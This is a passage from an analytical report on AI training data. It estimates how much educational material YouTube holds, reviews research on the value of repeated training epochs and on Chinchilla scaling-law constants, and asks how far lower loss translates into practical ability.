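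If half of YouTube's hours have usable speech, and people talk for half of the time in those hours, the yield falls to about 6.5 trillion tokens, still including re-uploads and songs. The public web has perhaps 60 to 100 trillion tokens of distinct, usable text, so transcribing all of YouTube would add roughly a tenth to that, and most of the addition would be casual talk.

### How much of it teaches

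YouTube doesn't publish how many hours of teaching it has, so any estimate has to start from the categories that uploaders choose. These are unreliable because the default category, "People & Blogs", contains more than half of all videos. McGrady and colleagues found that, outside the default category, 8% of English videos were in Education and 4% in "Howto & Style", or about 5% and 2% of all English videos. Education's share of Hindi videos was 22% without the default category and about 7% with it.

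Shares of running time are harder to find. A blog post, *Aggregate data, by uploader-chosen category*, gives them for 10,062 videos. Education videos made up 6% of the collection but 9% of its hours, because they were longer than average, with a mean length of 16 minutes. "Howto & Style" made up another 2.5% of the hours. These videos are much more popular than average, with a median of 489 views, so they aren't a representative sample of YouTube. But the share of Education videos is close to that in the random English sample, which suggests that the figures are roughly right.

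From these shares it is possible to put rough bounds on the amount of teaching among the 2.3 billion hours on YouTube:

- **Low estimate.** Half of the hours labelled Education really teach something, and nothing else on the site does. That gives about 100 million hours.
- **High estimate.** Everything labelled Education or "Howto & Style" teaches something, and uploaders have put an equal amount of teaching in other categories. That gives about 530 million hours.

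Transcripts of the teaching videos would contain 1 to 6 trillion tokens, and the footage, at 30 tokens a second, would contain 11 to 57 trillion. The transcripts probably hold about as many tokens as academic papers at the low end of that range and digitised books at the high end. Both ends could be wrong by a factor of two or more, since many "educational" videos are nursery rhymes or quizzes, and the estimates ignore pauses and duplicates.

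Recorded university courses can only be a small part of this. If 1,000 universities had each published 100 lecture courses of 30 hours each, the total would be 3 million hours, or about 34 billion tokens of speech, roughly five times the size of English Wikipedia. Even if 20,000 universities had done the same, which is surely far too many, the total would be 60 million hours, or about 700 billion tokens.

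These amounts are tiny as training data, but they far exceed the teaching a student receives. Twelve years of school at 1,000 hours a year and a degree with 40 courses of 30 hours each come to about 13,000 hours. The low estimate for teaching on YouTube is more than 7,000 times that. Many of those hours must cover the same popular subjects, such as school algebra and introductory programming, so another million hours would mostly repeat existing ones. The total doesn't show whether anyone has filmed the more specialised parts of an actuary's or an auditor's training.

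Some of the most useful footage for intellectual work may not be labelled as teaching. A recorded board meeting shows people raising objections and changing their minds, which the published minutes usually leave out. Such recordings are public, but the random samples suggest that video game footage heavily outnumbers them.

### Access to YouTube's videos

McGrady and colleagues cite an April 2024 *New York Times* report that OpenAI and Google had both used YouTube videos as a source of new text. According to the report, OpenAI built Whisper to process YouTube videos in bulk.

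Google owns YouTube, so it doesn't need to crawl the site, but everyone else faces growing obstacles. Zheng and colleagues say that YouTube has become quicker to slow down or block computers that send automated queries. They attribute this at least partly to companies that collect videos to train commercial AI models. YouTube has also begun to tie video delivery to a viewing session, whereas downloaders could previously find direct addresses for the picture and sound. Volunteers who maintain a popular download tool have found ways around the change, but the tool often stops working for a while. The official interface for researchers is no substitute, because it limits how much data they can retrieve and what they can use it for.

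The size of the footage is also an obstacle. At one gigabyte an hour, 2.3 billion hours would fill 2.3 million terabytes, while a hundred trillion tokens of text take up about 400 terabytes. Another company could more easily collect only the sound, or only the teaching videos, which would fill 100,000 to 530,000 terabytes at the same quality.

Permission is harder to sort out for a video than for a web page, because a single upload can contain a song, a film clip and the faces of people who never agreed to appear. Zuckerman and McGrady point out that some uploaders may not realise their videos are public by default, or may assume nobody will find them. Zuckerman and McGrady share their lists of videos only with researchers who accept privacy rules. A developer that wanted to avoid most copyright problems could start with YouTube-Commons, a collection of freely licensed videos, but would have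 to give up most of YouTube.

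## How far repeated training on the same data can go

A developer who can't get more text or video can train on the existing data again. In the early years of large language models, most developers used each document only once. Experiments since 2023 have shown that a few extra passes over the same text help almost as much as new text. Later passes help much less, and eventually they make the model worse. How soon that happens depends on the size of the model, the amount of distinct text and the training settings.

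### The value of the first few passes

*Scaling Data-Constrained Language Models* (Muennighoff, Rush and colleagues, 2023) reports the experiments that most later work starts from. The team trained more than 400 models, with 10 million to 9 billion parameters, for up to 1,500 passes through the training data. One model with 8.7 billion parameters was trained on 44 billion tokens four times, and another of the same size was trained on 178 billion unique tokens once. The first model's final loss was only 0.5% higher.

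To describe results like this, they replaced the number of training tokens in the Chinchilla law with a smaller number, the effective data D′:

D′ = U × [1 + τ(1 − e^(−(R−1)/τ))]

U is the number of unique tokens, R is the number of epochs, and τ is a constant that sets how quickly repeated text loses its value. After one epoch, D′ equals U. Each of the next few epochs adds nearly another U, and later ones add less and less. D′ cannot exceed (1 + τ)U.

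The fit gave a τ of about 15. At that value, four epochs on the same text are worth 1 + 15 × (1 − e^(−3/15)) ≈ 3.7 epochs of fresh text, and any number of epochs is worth at most 16. The table compares this with a τ of 7.75, which Lovelace and colleagues got by fitting the same formula to their own models.

| Epochs | Worth in fresh epochs, τ = 15 | Worth in fresh epochs, τ = 7.75 |
|---|---|---|
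| 2 | 2.0 | 1.9 |
| 4 | 3.7 | 3.5 |
| 8 | 6.6 | 5.6 |
| 16 | 10.5 | 7.6 |
| 40 | 14.9 | 8.7 |
| No limit | 16 | 8.75 |

The two columns nearly agree at four epochs, which is one reason the four-epoch finding has held up fairly well, but they differ by almost a factor of two at the limit. Lovelace and colleagues used a different web collection and a newer model design, and they raised τ to 14 by changing one training setting. So τ isn't a fixed property of text, and the ceiling of 16 is much less certain than the value of the first few passes.

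Muennighoff and colleagues also tried filling the gap by adding Python code to English text. This increased the effective amount of training data up to twofold, even on tests that involved only ordinary language. Developers already train recent models on a great deal of code, so those models already have this benefit.

### When another pass makes the model worse

Too much repetition can make a model worse, but the effective-data formula only allows for repetition becoming useless. A model that sees the same text too often starts to overfit, which means it memorises the exact wording in a way that doesn't help it predict new text. When Muennighoff and colleagues trained models for 44 epochs, the models' loss on new text began to rise partway through training, and their results were much worse than the formula predicted.

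Lovelace and colleagues went back to the Chinchilla law and added a penalty for overfitting. They fitted it to models with 15 million to 1 billion parameters, trained for up to 16 epochs. The simplest version is

L = E + A/N^α + B/(UR)^β + P(R − 1)N/U

Repeated tokens count in full in the third term, so they still help. But every extra epoch also adds PN/U to the loss, a penalty that grows with the size of the model and shrinks as the amount of unique text increases. P measures how easily a training set-up overfits. With this one added constant, the law explained 95% of the variation in loss among their repeated runs, compared with 58% for the effective-data formula. It also did better on the runs Muennighoff and colleagues had published.

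More epochs stop helping when the penalty for another pass equals the gain from it. Setting the derivative of L with respect to R to zero gives

R^(1+β) = βB × U^(1−β)/(PN)

With their fitted constants and 400 million unique tokens, the best number of epochs is about 11 for a model with 250 million parameters, 7 for one with 500 million and 4 for one with a billion. These figures are rough. A more complicated version of the law, in which each extra epoch does more damage than the one before, fits the data better and gives 6 epochs instead of 7 for the 500-million-parameter model.

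The new law also changes how a developer should use extra computation. Lovelace and colleagues tested this with a budget of 500 million unique tokens and 2 × 10^19 operations. Under the Chinchilla law, which counts every repeated token as new, the best choice was a model with 700 million parameters trained for 10 epochs. Under the effective-data formula it was 950 million parameters and 7 epochs, and under the new law it was 2.2 billion parameters and 3 epochs. They trained all three, and the largest model, trained for the fewest epochs, predicted new text best.

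Muennighoff and colleagues had given the opposite advice, to prefer smaller models and more epochs. Lovelace and colleagues trace the disagreement to the older study's version of the Chinchilla law, which used constants fitted to other researchers' models. Those constants explained only 71% of the variation in loss among that study's own single-epoch runs. New constants fitted to those runs explained 99%, and they reversed the advice. This seems a convincing explanation of the formula's advice, but it doesn't account for one of the older study's experiments. With 25 billion unique tokens, a model 27% smaller than the Chinchilla law recommended beat one of the recommended size.

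The most useful practical finding is that stronger weight decay lets developers repeat data more times before the benefit runs out. Weight decay pulls every parameter slightly towards zero at each training step, which makes it harder for a model to memorise details. When Lovelace and colleagues raised it from the usual 0.1 to 1.0, P fell by about 70%. For the model with 500 million parameters and 400 million unique tokens, the best number of epochs rises from about 7 to about 12. Strong weight decay made models worse if they saw the text only once, so it helps only when data is scarce and the developer has computation to spare.

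### Measuring what a repeated token is worth

A fitted law can hide errors, because several combinations of constants may fit the same runs. Chai and Xiong (2026), in *What Is a Repeated Token Worth?*, measured the value of repetition more directly. For each model size they trained a series of models on different amounts of text, one pass each. When a model with repeated data reached a certain loss, they could look up how much fresh text would have produced the same loss. If that amount is U_eq and D is the total number of training tokens, repeats included, then a repeated token is worth

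(U_eq − U)/(D − U)

of a fresh one. For example, a model with 59 million parameters went through 25 billion tokens twice and matched a model of the same size trained on 46.2 billion fresh tokens. The second pass of 25 billion tokens was therefore worth 21.2 billion, or 0.85 of its size. Even this method is imprecise when the model has seen so much text that more barely helps. A change in the loss too small to measure reliably would have moved the answer anywhere from 0.63 to 1.12.

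Their main experiment covered models from 23 million to 361 million parameters. A token in the second epoch was worth between 0.87 and 1.02 of a fresh one, so a second pass was nearly as useful as new data for every model and budget. The average value of repeated tokens then fell, fastest for models with little text per parameter. With 5 training tokens per parameter, the average was zero or below by the eighth epoch, so the model would have done at least as well if training had stopped after one. With 300 tokens per parameter, the average was still 0.65 at the eighth epoch.

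Chai and Xiong summarise this with a critical number of epochs, R_c, at which repeated tokens are worth half as much as fresh ones on average:

R_c ≈ 2.7 × (D/N)^0.24

The formula gives about 5.5 epochs at 20 tokens per parameter and about 10.6 at 300. The measured values were 4.0 to 5.3 for budgets of up to 20 tokens per parameter and 10.0 to 11.8 at 300. The formula is therefore slightly too high at the lower budgets.

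Counting only unique text makes the difference easier to understand. D includes repeats, so 20 tokens per parameter over 5.5 epochs is 3.6 unique tokens per parameter, while 300 over 10.6 epochs is 28. A model with less unique text per parameter has more room to memorise it.

These values are lower than the older effective-data formula gives. If repeated tokens are worth half as much as fresh ones, 5.5 epochs are worth 1 + 4.5/2 = 3.25 epochs of fresh text, but the formula with τ = 15 gives 4.9. For 10.6 epochs, the figures are 5.8 and 8.1. Some of this gap may come from the training settings, because Chai and Xiong used no weight decay.

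The formula looks encouraging for companies that overtrain their models, because they use far more than 20 tokens per parameter. But it is based on dense models, and most of the largest recent models are sparse. A sparse model's inactive parameters can also store memorised text, which may be why Tramel puts the useful limit for such models at only about two passes over the data.

The evidence also conflicts directly. Chai and Xiong report that Qin and colleagues, in another 2026 study, found repeated tokens becoming *less* valuable as the number of tokens per parameter rises. Qin and colleagues inferred the values from a fitted law, a method that gave no consistent trend when Chai and Xiong tried it on their own runs. Qin and colleagues also adjusted weight decay for each run and sometimes set it very high, so the two results may describe different training conditions. Neither paper establishes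 which result applies to a large company's training run.

### Why studies disagree about larger models

Some papers report that larger models tolerate less repetition, and others find little difference or even the reverse. Chai and Xiong's explanation is that the studies kept different things constant as the models grew. They ran all three versions of the experiment:

| What stays constant as models grow | Model sizes | Result on web text |
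|---|---|---|
| Unique tokens, at 1 billion | 127 million to 2 billion parameters | The best number of epochs fell from 15 to 4 |
| Unique tokens per parameter, at 2.5 | 23 million to 1.2 billion parameters | The best number of epochs stayed near 4 |
| Total tokens per parameter, at 20, with half of them from a subset seen eight times | 45 million to 1.2 billion parameters | The cost of repetition fell by about a third |

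A single quantity explains most of this, the number of extra epochs divided by the number of unique tokens per parameter, or (R − 1)N/U. The same combination appears in Lovelace and colleagues' penalty. Doubling a model's size while keeping the text the same doubles this quantity and roughly doubles the harm from repetition. If the unique text doubles too, the harm hardly changes. Most of the remaining improvement in the last row seems to come from the embeddings, the parameters that represent individual tokens, which make up a smaller share of larger models.

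In *Larger Datasets Can Be Repeated More*, Yan, Wen and colleagues (2025) proved that for linear regression, a simple statistical model, the number of useful epochs grows with the size of the dataset. The effective-data formula, by contrast, gives four epochs the same relative value whether the dataset has a million tokens or a trillion. They then trained a language model with 300 million parameters on 200 million to 2 billion unique tokens. Epochs took longer to lose a quarter of their value on larger datasets, and with a billion tokens this happened after about five epochs. Because the model stayed the same size, larger datasets also gave it more unique text per parameter, so this result fits Chai and Xiong's account.

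The first row of the table is the relevant one for public data. The stock of public data grows slowly while companies want larger models, so each new model has less unique text per parameter than the last. Repetition will therefore become less useful as models grow, unless developers improve their training methods.

Adding parameters and epochs together doesn't avoid this limit. In Chai and Xiong's fitted results for 500 million unique tokens, the best model had 164 million parameters and trained for 5.3 epochs. Within the range they studied, every way of using more computation than that increased the loss. They note that the limit depends on the training recipe, and that strong weight decay and combining several models can move it.

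### Which text can be repeated, and in what order

Code tolerates less repetition than prose. Chai and Xiong trained the same small model separately on seven kinds of text. After 16 epochs, the model trained on GitHub code was well past its best performance, but the one trained on books had not become worse. In another experiment, 12 epochs of web text still beat a single epoch at every model size, while 12 epochs of code were clearly worse than one. They link this to how predictable the text is. Code repeats a small set of words, so a model quickly learns its general patterns and then memorises the rest. This is unfortunate because good code is one of the kinds of text developers most want more of.

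The order of the repeats matters too. A model ends up much worse if it trains on one block of text many times in a row before moving to the next than if it goes through the whole collection before starting again. In one set of runs, repeating block by block raised the loss by up to 0.46 bits per byte of text, while training the same kind of model for eight epochs instead of one raised it by only a small fraction of that. Spreading the repeats over many documents also works slightly better than concentrating them on a few.

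That last point matters for near-duplicates, such as a news agency report that hundreds of websites publish with different headlines. A program that looks for exact copies counts every version as unique, but a model learns little from the hundredth version. One pass through web text can therefore already include many repeats, as with FineWeb, and some documents recur far more often than others. According to Chai and Xiong, *Scale Dependent Data Duplication* (Kazdan and colleagues, 2026) relates overlap in meaning between documents to repeated training on a finite collection. If documents that share only their meaning have the same effect as repeats, the web contains fewer unique tokens than it appears to, and a developer can usefully make fewer further passes through them.

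Mild duplication seems to do little harm. Chai and Xiong measured almost no harm when half of a model's training came from text it saw twice. When that half came from text it saw eight times, the harm was at least five times larger, though still far smaller than the harm from repeating an entire small dataset many times. Text that appears on ten million websites, such as a cookie notice, should therefore concern developers more than a news report that appears on two.

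### Making each pass different

If repetition is a problem because the model sees exactly the same text again, a developer could present the text differently each time. A simple way is to vary how the text is split into tokens, so that "reading" is one token in the first pass and "read" plus "ing" in the next. Chai and Xiong found that this made models slightly worse at four epochs or fewer but much better at 16, removing about three quarters of the increase in loss between 4 and 16 epochs. More ambitiously, a developer could have a model rewrite the documents, which produces synthetic data.

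Diffusion language models can learn more from repeated data because their prediction task changes from one pass to the next. An ordinary language model always predicts the next token from the ones before it, so every pass over a document repeats the same task. A diffusion model usually learns by filling in tokens that have been hidden at random. One pass might hide the end of a sentence and the next might hide the verb and two nouns, so the same document provides a very large number of different tasks.

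There is some evidence that training a model to predict hidden tokens helps it learn from repeated data. Lovelace and colleagues cite Ni and colleagues' *Diffusion Language Models Are Super Data Learners* (2025) for the finding that tolerance for repetition depends on what the model is trained to predict. *Training Optimal Large Diffusion Language Models* (2025) seeks a scaling law for diffusion models that developers could use to estimate how many epochs are possible before performance falls, and how to divide computation between a larger model and more epochs. The paper assumes that data is the real limit because computation is "effectively unbounded", which is an exaggeration because developers have limited budgets. Learning from hidden tokens also takes more computation, because the model practises only on the tokens hidden in a given pass, typically about half on average.

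Even if diffusion models can use many more passes, they may not replace next-token models soon, because a company that switched would have to give up years of experience in training and running them. But diffusion models are good evidence that the limit of a few epochs is partly due to the training method, not just the text.

### Spending far more computation on the same text

In *Pre-training under infinite compute*, Kim, Kotha and colleagues (2025) studied how much a developer could get out of a fixed amount of text with unlimited computation. They used 200 million tokens of web text, about 160 million words. As a sensible baseline, they repeated the text, made the model larger and chose the best number of epochs for each size. This soon stopped helping, and a model with 1.4 billion parameters did worse than one with 600 million.

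They improved on the baseline in two steps. The first was regularisation, which uses methods such as weight decay to discourage memorisation. The largest models needed about 30 times the usual weight decay. With the right settings for each size, larger models kept getting better, and the 1.4-billion-parameter model did as well as the baseline would have done with 2.09 times as much text.

The other step was to train several models on the same text, each from a different random starting point, and average their predictions. Such a group, called an ensemble, helps because each model picks up somewhat different patterns, so their mistakes partly cancel out. An ensemble of three models with 300 million parameters each did better than Kim and colleagues' estimate for a single model of unlimited size.

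With both steps together, they estimate that a developer could reach the baseline's loss with 5.17 times less data. This is the paper's most quoted result, but it applies only in the limit of infinitely many, infinitely large models. The best ensemble they trained, five models with 1.4 billion parameters each, was equivalent to giving the baseline 3.75 times as much data. They repeated the experiments with up to 1.6 billion tokens and found similar gains, which gives some reason to think the method would also help with larger datasets.

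An ensemble of five models takes five times as much computation to run as one of them, but a developer can avoid most of the extra computation by training a single model on text the ensemble generates. Kim and colleagues did this with an ensemble of eight models, mixing the generated text with the original text. The new model was one eighth of the ensemble's size and kept 83% of the improvement. The method even worked, to a lesser extent, when the text came from a single model of the same size as the new one. The generated text is a simple form of synthetic data, although all of the information in it comes from the original 200 million tokens.

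Kim and colleagues also tried a more practical task, improving an existing model's mathematics with further training. An ensemble of eight models trained on 4 billion tokens of mathematical text averaged 40.6% on three tests, while a single model trained on the full 73 billion tokens scored 39.2%. The comparison slightly favours the ensemble, because Kim and colleagues tuned its settings but the single model used those of an older recipe. Still, the result shows that a developer can sometimes compensate for having little specialised text by using more computation.

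The obstacle is computation. Training five models with 1.4 billion parameters each, for about 16 passes through 200 million tokens, takes around 1.3 × 10^20 operations. A compute-optimal model for 200 million tokens would have 10 million parameters and take about 1.2 × 10^16 operations, so the ensemble needs roughly 10,000 times as much computation. Keeping the same proportions for 80 trillion unique tokens would take about 2 × 10^31 operations, which is 400 times as many as Nesov thought a $140 billion system could perform in a training run in 2028.

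A developer could get part of the benefit for much less money, since higher weight decay adds no expense by itself. But no one will be able to get the full gain on the largest datasets in the near future. Even a fivefold improvement in the use of data would delay the shortage by less than two years if training sets grow by a factor of 2.4 a year, as Villalobos and colleagues assumed.

### Repeating a few examples after pretraining

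Repetition seems to work differently after pretraining. In *Data Repetition Beats Data Scaling in Long-CoT Supervised Fine-Tuning*, Kopiczko, Vaze and colleagues (2026) trained base models on worked solutions to teach them to reason step by step. They kept the number of training steps constant and varied the number of different examples. A 7-billion-parameter model trained for 128 passes through 400 examples scored 12 to 26 percentage points higher on mathematics and science tests than the same model trained for one pass through 51,200 examples.

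The repeated examples seem to have taught the model a way of working, such as how to set out its reasoning and when to stop, and the mathematics itself probably came from pretraining. After one pass through the larger set, the model finished only 24% of its answers before it reached the length limit, and an unfinished answer scores nothing. After 32 passes through a smaller set, it finished about 89%. Training on solutions with wrong final answers also worked about as well as training on correct ones. Kopiczko and colleagues say they can't yet explain the effect. If pretraining did supply the mathematics, a few hundred demonstrations of a skill may not be enough in fields where little public material exists.

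This is still relevant to public data because it suggests that a model with broad knowledge may need only a few examples to learn how to apply it in a certain form. But we can infer little from it about knowledge that an auditor or litigator has and that was missing from the model's pretraining data. Repeating the public data any number of times would not supply that knowledge.

### Applying the results to the public stock

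The effective stock of about 300 trillion tokens already includes the benefit of repetition. It comes from only about 60 to 100 trillion tokens of distinct text, and four epochs on that text are equivalent to about 220 to 370 trillion fresh tokens under the effective-data formula. Planning four epochs on the full 300 trillion, for a total of 1,200 trillion, would therefore count the same benefit twice. Kim and colleagues' gain would add to the effective stock, because their baseline also repeated its data.

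The factor of 3 to 5 that Villalobos and colleagues allowed for repetition is consistent with Chai and Xiong's formula for a model with 10 trillion parameters and 80 trillion unique tokens, or 8 per parameter. By that formula, repeated tokens would fall to half the value of fresh ones after about 7 epochs. Training for those 7 epochs would help about as much as training once on 4 times as much unique text. The run would take about 3.4 × 10^28 operations, which is within the compute available to Nesov's 2028 system.

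The newer results are less favorable to plans for many more passes than that. *Musings on Text Data Wall* considers 20 passes through 100 trillion tokens with a 13-trillion-parameter model, or about 8 unique tokens per parameter. At the same ratio, a 127-million-parameter model in Chai and Xiong's experiments did best at about 15 passes and got worse after that. More weight decay would probably increase the best number of passes, but the last several would add very little for the compute they use.

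These calculations assume that results from small models carry over to very large ones. The largest comparison by Muennighoff and colleagues, with 8.7 billion parameters and 178 billion tokens, took about 9 × 10^21 operations. DeepSeek-V4-Pro's main training run took roughly 1,000 times as many, and the largest American models probably took far more. Chai and Xiong's main experiment stopped at 361 million parameters, and its largest run used about 1/40,000 as much computation as DeepSeek's. When training models from scratch, Kim and colleagues used at most 1.6 billion unique tokens, while Alibaba trained Qwen 3 on 36 trillion tokens in total.

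Scaling laws have often held over several orders of magnitude, so the small experiments are worth taking seriously. The ratio of unique text to parameters, which seems to matter most, can be the same in a small model as in a large one. But a larger model can memorise a passage after fewer repetitions, and it may detect when two documents make the same point in different words. Either could make repetition less valuable for frontier models than in these experiments. Most of the experiments also measured only how well the models predict text, so they can't show whether a model trained seven times on the same 80 trillion tokens would do an accountant's job as well as one trained on four times as much text.

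## What each further increase in data buys

The Chinchilla law predicts that the loss would fall surprisingly little if a developer obtained several times more text, or its equivalent through repetition. It is much harder to predict how that drop would affect a model's ability to do a lawyer's or an accountant's job.

### Putting numbers into the law

The constants in Hoffmann and colleagues' published formula were slightly wrong. *Chinchilla Scaling* (Besiroglu, Erdil and colleagues, 2024) recovered 240 of the original training runs from a chart, reading each run's loss from the colour of its dot. The published formula fitted these runs badly. It also implied that about 70 tokens per parameter was best, although Chinchilla had used 20. One of the original paper's lead authors later explained that the fitting program had stopped too early because it averaged the errors instead of adding them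 up.

With the new constants, the best ratio is again about 20 training tokens per parameter. *Evaluating the Robustness of Chinchilla Compute-Optimal Scaling* also supports the original advice, so the correction matters mainly for the predicted losses.

| Constant | Original, before rounding | 2024 re-estimate |
|---|---|---|
| E | 1.6934 | 1.8172 |
| A | 406.4 | 482.01 |
| α | 0.3392 | 0.3478 |
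| B | 410.7 | 2,085.43 |
| β | 0.2849 | 0.3658 |

Increasing the data tenfold divides the data term, B/D^β, by 10^β. This cuts the term by 48% with the original constants and 57% with the new ones, so each tenfold increase lowers it by about half as much as the one before.

The table below gives the data term for three amounts of text, and the total loss for a model with one parameter for every 20 tokens.

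| Training tokens | Data term, original | Data term, 2024 | Total loss, original | Total loss, 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 15 trillion | 0.072 | 0.032 | 1.804 | 1.884 |
| 100 trillion | 0.042 | 0.016 | 1.756 | 1.851 |
| 300 trillion | 0.031 | 0.011 | 1.738 | 1.840 |

Increasing the training data from 15 trillion tokens, about what Meta used for Llama 3, to the whole effective stock of 300 trillion lowers the loss by 2 to 4%. This takes 400 times as much computation, because the model has to grow along with the data. With the 2024 constants, the typical probability the model gives to the correct next token rises from 15.2% to 15.9%.

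Small differences in loss have mattered before. Chinchilla was clearly a better model than Gopher, yet the same formula puts the gap between them at 0.026 with the new constants, or 0.046 with the original ones. The step from 15 to 300 trillion tokens is about one and a half times as large as that gap.

These figures are extrapolations, because the constants were fitted to training runs that used at most 500 billion tokens, and 300 trillion is 600 times as many. The estimate of E, the lowest possible loss, has a standard error of 0.03. That is about three times the whole data term at 300 trillion tokens under the new constants, so the fit can't be used to tell how close a model trained on that much data would get to E.

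Other constants may fit the same runs equally well. Mlodozeniec and Frei (2026), in *Ambiguous Fits*, searched for them in four published sets of training runs and extended each fit to 300 times the computation of the largest run. Fits at least as good as the standard procedure's differed by a factor of 14 to 146 in the predicted computation needed to reach a given loss. Part of that difference exists because the standard procedure doesn't find the best fit. But on artificial data, two fits within 1% of the best possible still differed by a factor of 75.

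Because computation grows with the square of the data, these are factors of about 4 and 12 in data. If a developer needs 100 trillion tokens to reach some loss under one fit, the requirement under an equally good fit might be 400 trillion or 1,200 trillion.

The form of the law is uncertain too. *Skaling* (2026) compared the Chinchilla form with one in which model size and data interact. When both were fitted to a limited set of runs, the Chinchilla form's error on the most distant runs was about six times the other form's, but the errors were nearly equal when both were fitted to the full set.

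### Enlarging the model when the text runs out

With the data fixed at 300 trillion tokens, using a larger model can give at most the equivalent of about 100 times more compute-optimal training. Villalobos and colleagues calculated that achieving this gain would take 100 to 1,000 times more actual computation. They thought this could sustain progress, at a falling rate, for another three to six years before it levelled off.

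The table shows the gain at each step, calculated with the 2024 constants and starting from a model with 15 trillion parameters. "Equivalent" means how much extra computation would give the same loss if the developer could also add text.

| Increase in model size and computation | Equivalent with unlimited text |
|---|---|
| 10 times | 7 times |
| 100 times | 25 times |
| 1,000 times | 47 times |
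| No limit | 83 times |

The first tenfold increase in data is good value, unlike most of the increase beyond it. But it would be very expensive, because the starting point already takes 2.7 × 10^28 operations, about half of what Nesov thought a $140 billion training system could perform in 2028.

The calculation is probably somewhat optimistic, because it treats all 300 trillion tokens as fresh text, although that figure includes repeated uses.

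### Rare facts and the long tail

More text keeps helping models that have already seen trillions of words. The usual explanation is that language contains a huge number of facts and patterns, most of which are rare. A fact that appears once in every billion tokens appears 15,000 times in a training set of 15 trillion tokens. One that appears once in every trillion appears only 15 times, which may be too few for current methods to learn it, but it would appear 300 times in a set of 300 trillion.

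A simple model of this produces a law of the same form as the data term:

1. Rank facts from most to least common, and suppose that the fact at rank k appears with a frequency proportional to k^−(1+a), where a is a positive constant.
2. Suppose a model learns a fact once it has seen it some fixed number of times. Then D tokens are enough to learn every fact up to a rank K, which grows as D^(1/(1+a)).
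3. The remaining facts still cause errors. Their combined frequency is proportional to K^−a, or D^(−a/(1+a)).

This is B/D^β with β = a/(1+a). The number of facts the model has learned grows as D^(1−β). With the fitted values of β, a model trained on ten times as much text learns four to five times as many facts, but its loss hardly falls because the new facts are so rare that they affect very few predictions.

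Much of what a specialist knows is rare in public text. If a fact about auditing appears once in a trillion tokens of web text but once in a million tokens of auditors' working papers, then 300 million tokens of working papers contain it as many times as 300 trillion tokens of web text. For a particular skill, a small, relevant collection can therefore be more useful than all the extra text a developer could crawl.

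Enoch and Dohmatob (2026) give a more careful version of this explanation in *Exact Scaling Laws for a Random-Features Bigram Model*. They studied a toy language model that predicts each word from the one before it, and showed that when a few words are very common and most are rare, the benefit of making the model larger also follows a power law. So the long tail may explain why both bigger models and more data keep helping.

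*Deriving neural scaling laws from the statistics of natural language* (Cagnetta, Raventós and colleagues, 2026) starts from a different property of language, which is that the statistical link between two words weakens as they get farther apart. A model therefore needs more data to detect the links between distant words. The paper calculates the data exponent from how quickly those links weaken and how quickly extra context makes the next word easier to predict, without fitting it to any training runs. The predictions matched experiments well, but only on two small collections, TinyStories and WikiText.

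In both accounts, the returns from more data shrink steadily but never stop. Progress would stop only for some other reason, such as running out of text.

### When the next trillion tokens are worse

The law assumes that every additional token comes from the same mixture as the earlier ones, but developers use encyclopedias, books, papers and the best web pages first, so what remains is mostly worse. Much of it also rewords earlier training data, as when thousands of people review the same phone.

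Suppose each additional token is a third as useful as an earlier one. A developer who goes from 15 to 100 trillion tokens then ends up with the equivalent of 43 trillion, and the data term falls by 32%, compared with 50% if quality had stayed the same. The one-third figure is only an illustration, and nobody seems to have measured the true figure for the text that leading companies haven't yet used.

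Better filters can raise the quality of added data by finding good pages that earlier filters discarded, but they can't do this forever. A developer who has already trained on every good textbook can't expect the next few trillion tokens to contain many more.

### What a small fall in loss means for ability

Loss is an average over all tokens, and most of them are either easy or almost impossible to predict. A further improvement can therefore be concentrated in a small share of tokens. If the whole fall of 0.044 between 15 and 300 trillion training tokens came from one predicted token in a hundred, the model would typically give the correct token about 80 times as much probability in those cases. It might go from almost never getting them right to usually doing so. These could be the tokens that matter, such as the tax rate in an accountant's letter.

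In small, controlled experiments, researchers can predict a model's ability from its loss. *Bridging Compute- and Data-Optimal Pretraining* (2026) reports results for models with 14 million to 600 million parameters, some trained on repeated text and some on paraphrases. On every task, models with lower loss did better, and all the models fell on the same curve.

Results are much less predictable across different tasks and training sets. *Scaling Laws Are Unreliable for Downstream Tasks* (Lourie, Hu and Cho, 2025) re-examined 46 tasks from an earlier study. Results improved smoothly and predictably as loss fell on only 18 of them (39%). On the others, results jumped suddenly, moved up and down, got worse, were too noisy to read or showed no trend. The test was strict, because a task with a sudden jump counted as a failure even if larger models did much better on it.

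Two of their other findings bear directly on the extra data:

- **The text used to measure loss matters.** On one reading test, models trained on one web collection looked better or worse than models trained on another, depending on whether the researchers measured loss on web pages or on computer code. A lower loss on web text may therefore show little about ability in law.
- **A small range of loss can hide a trend.** One set of models showed no improvement on a question-answering test because their losses were too similar. A set with a wider range showed the trend more clearly. Since 15 and 300 trillion tokens are only 0.04 to 0.07 apart in loss, some real gains might be hard to see on any one test.

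Krajewski, Shidani and colleagues (2025), in *Revisiting the Scaling Properties of Downstream Metrics in Large Language Model Training*, are more optimistic. They trained models with up to 17 billion parameters and skipped loss altogether, predicting accuracy directly from computation with the formula

−log Q = A/C^α

Q is the share of questions answered correctly, adjusted for guessing, and C is the computation. A and α are constants fitted separately for each test. On twelve common tests, the formula predicted the results of runs up to 6.7 times larger with an average error of 2 percentage points.

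The formula also explains how gradual progress can look abrupt. Suppose α is 0.3, so that ten times more computation halves −log Q. Each tenfold increase then raises accuracy to its square root. Accuracy that starts at 0.01% rises to 1%, then 10%, 32%, 56% and 75%. Someone who saw only the first step would conclude that the model couldn't do the task, and the later gains would look like a breakthrough. Near the top, progress seems to plateau, because going from 75% to 87% takes another tenfold increase.

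Krajewski and colleagues fitted this formula without runs that scored less than 5 points above guessing, which seriously limits its use for predicting whether more data would give a model a skill it doesn't have yet. *Hinted Scaling Laws* (2026) addresses this limit by giving models varying amounts of help with each problem. Accuracy rose smoothly with help, even for models that scored near zero without it. The researchers used these results to forecast the largest model's unaided accuracy with a typical error of 4.3 percentage points, compared with 21 for an ordinary scaling law.

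This suggests that some apparently sudden abilities develop gradually in ways the usual score doesn't show. It doesn't mean that enough data will produce every ability. *Neural Neural Scaling Laws* (2026) notes that some tasks level off and others get worse as models grow. Even so, an ordinary curve fitted to each task predicted accuracy on 66 tasks with an average error of 3.6%, and a neural network trained to make such forecasts reduced the error to 2%. Forecasters can therefore predict scores on existing tests fairly well if they don't extrapolate far. None of these studies measured whether a model could do a whole job.

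### Whether pretraining stalled

The debate over diminishing returns intensified in late 2024, when news outlets reported that larger pretraining runs at leading companies had improved their models less than expected. OpenAI released GPT-4.5 in February 2025. It was trained with about ten times as much computation as GPT-4, but it disappointed the company, which soon withdrew it.

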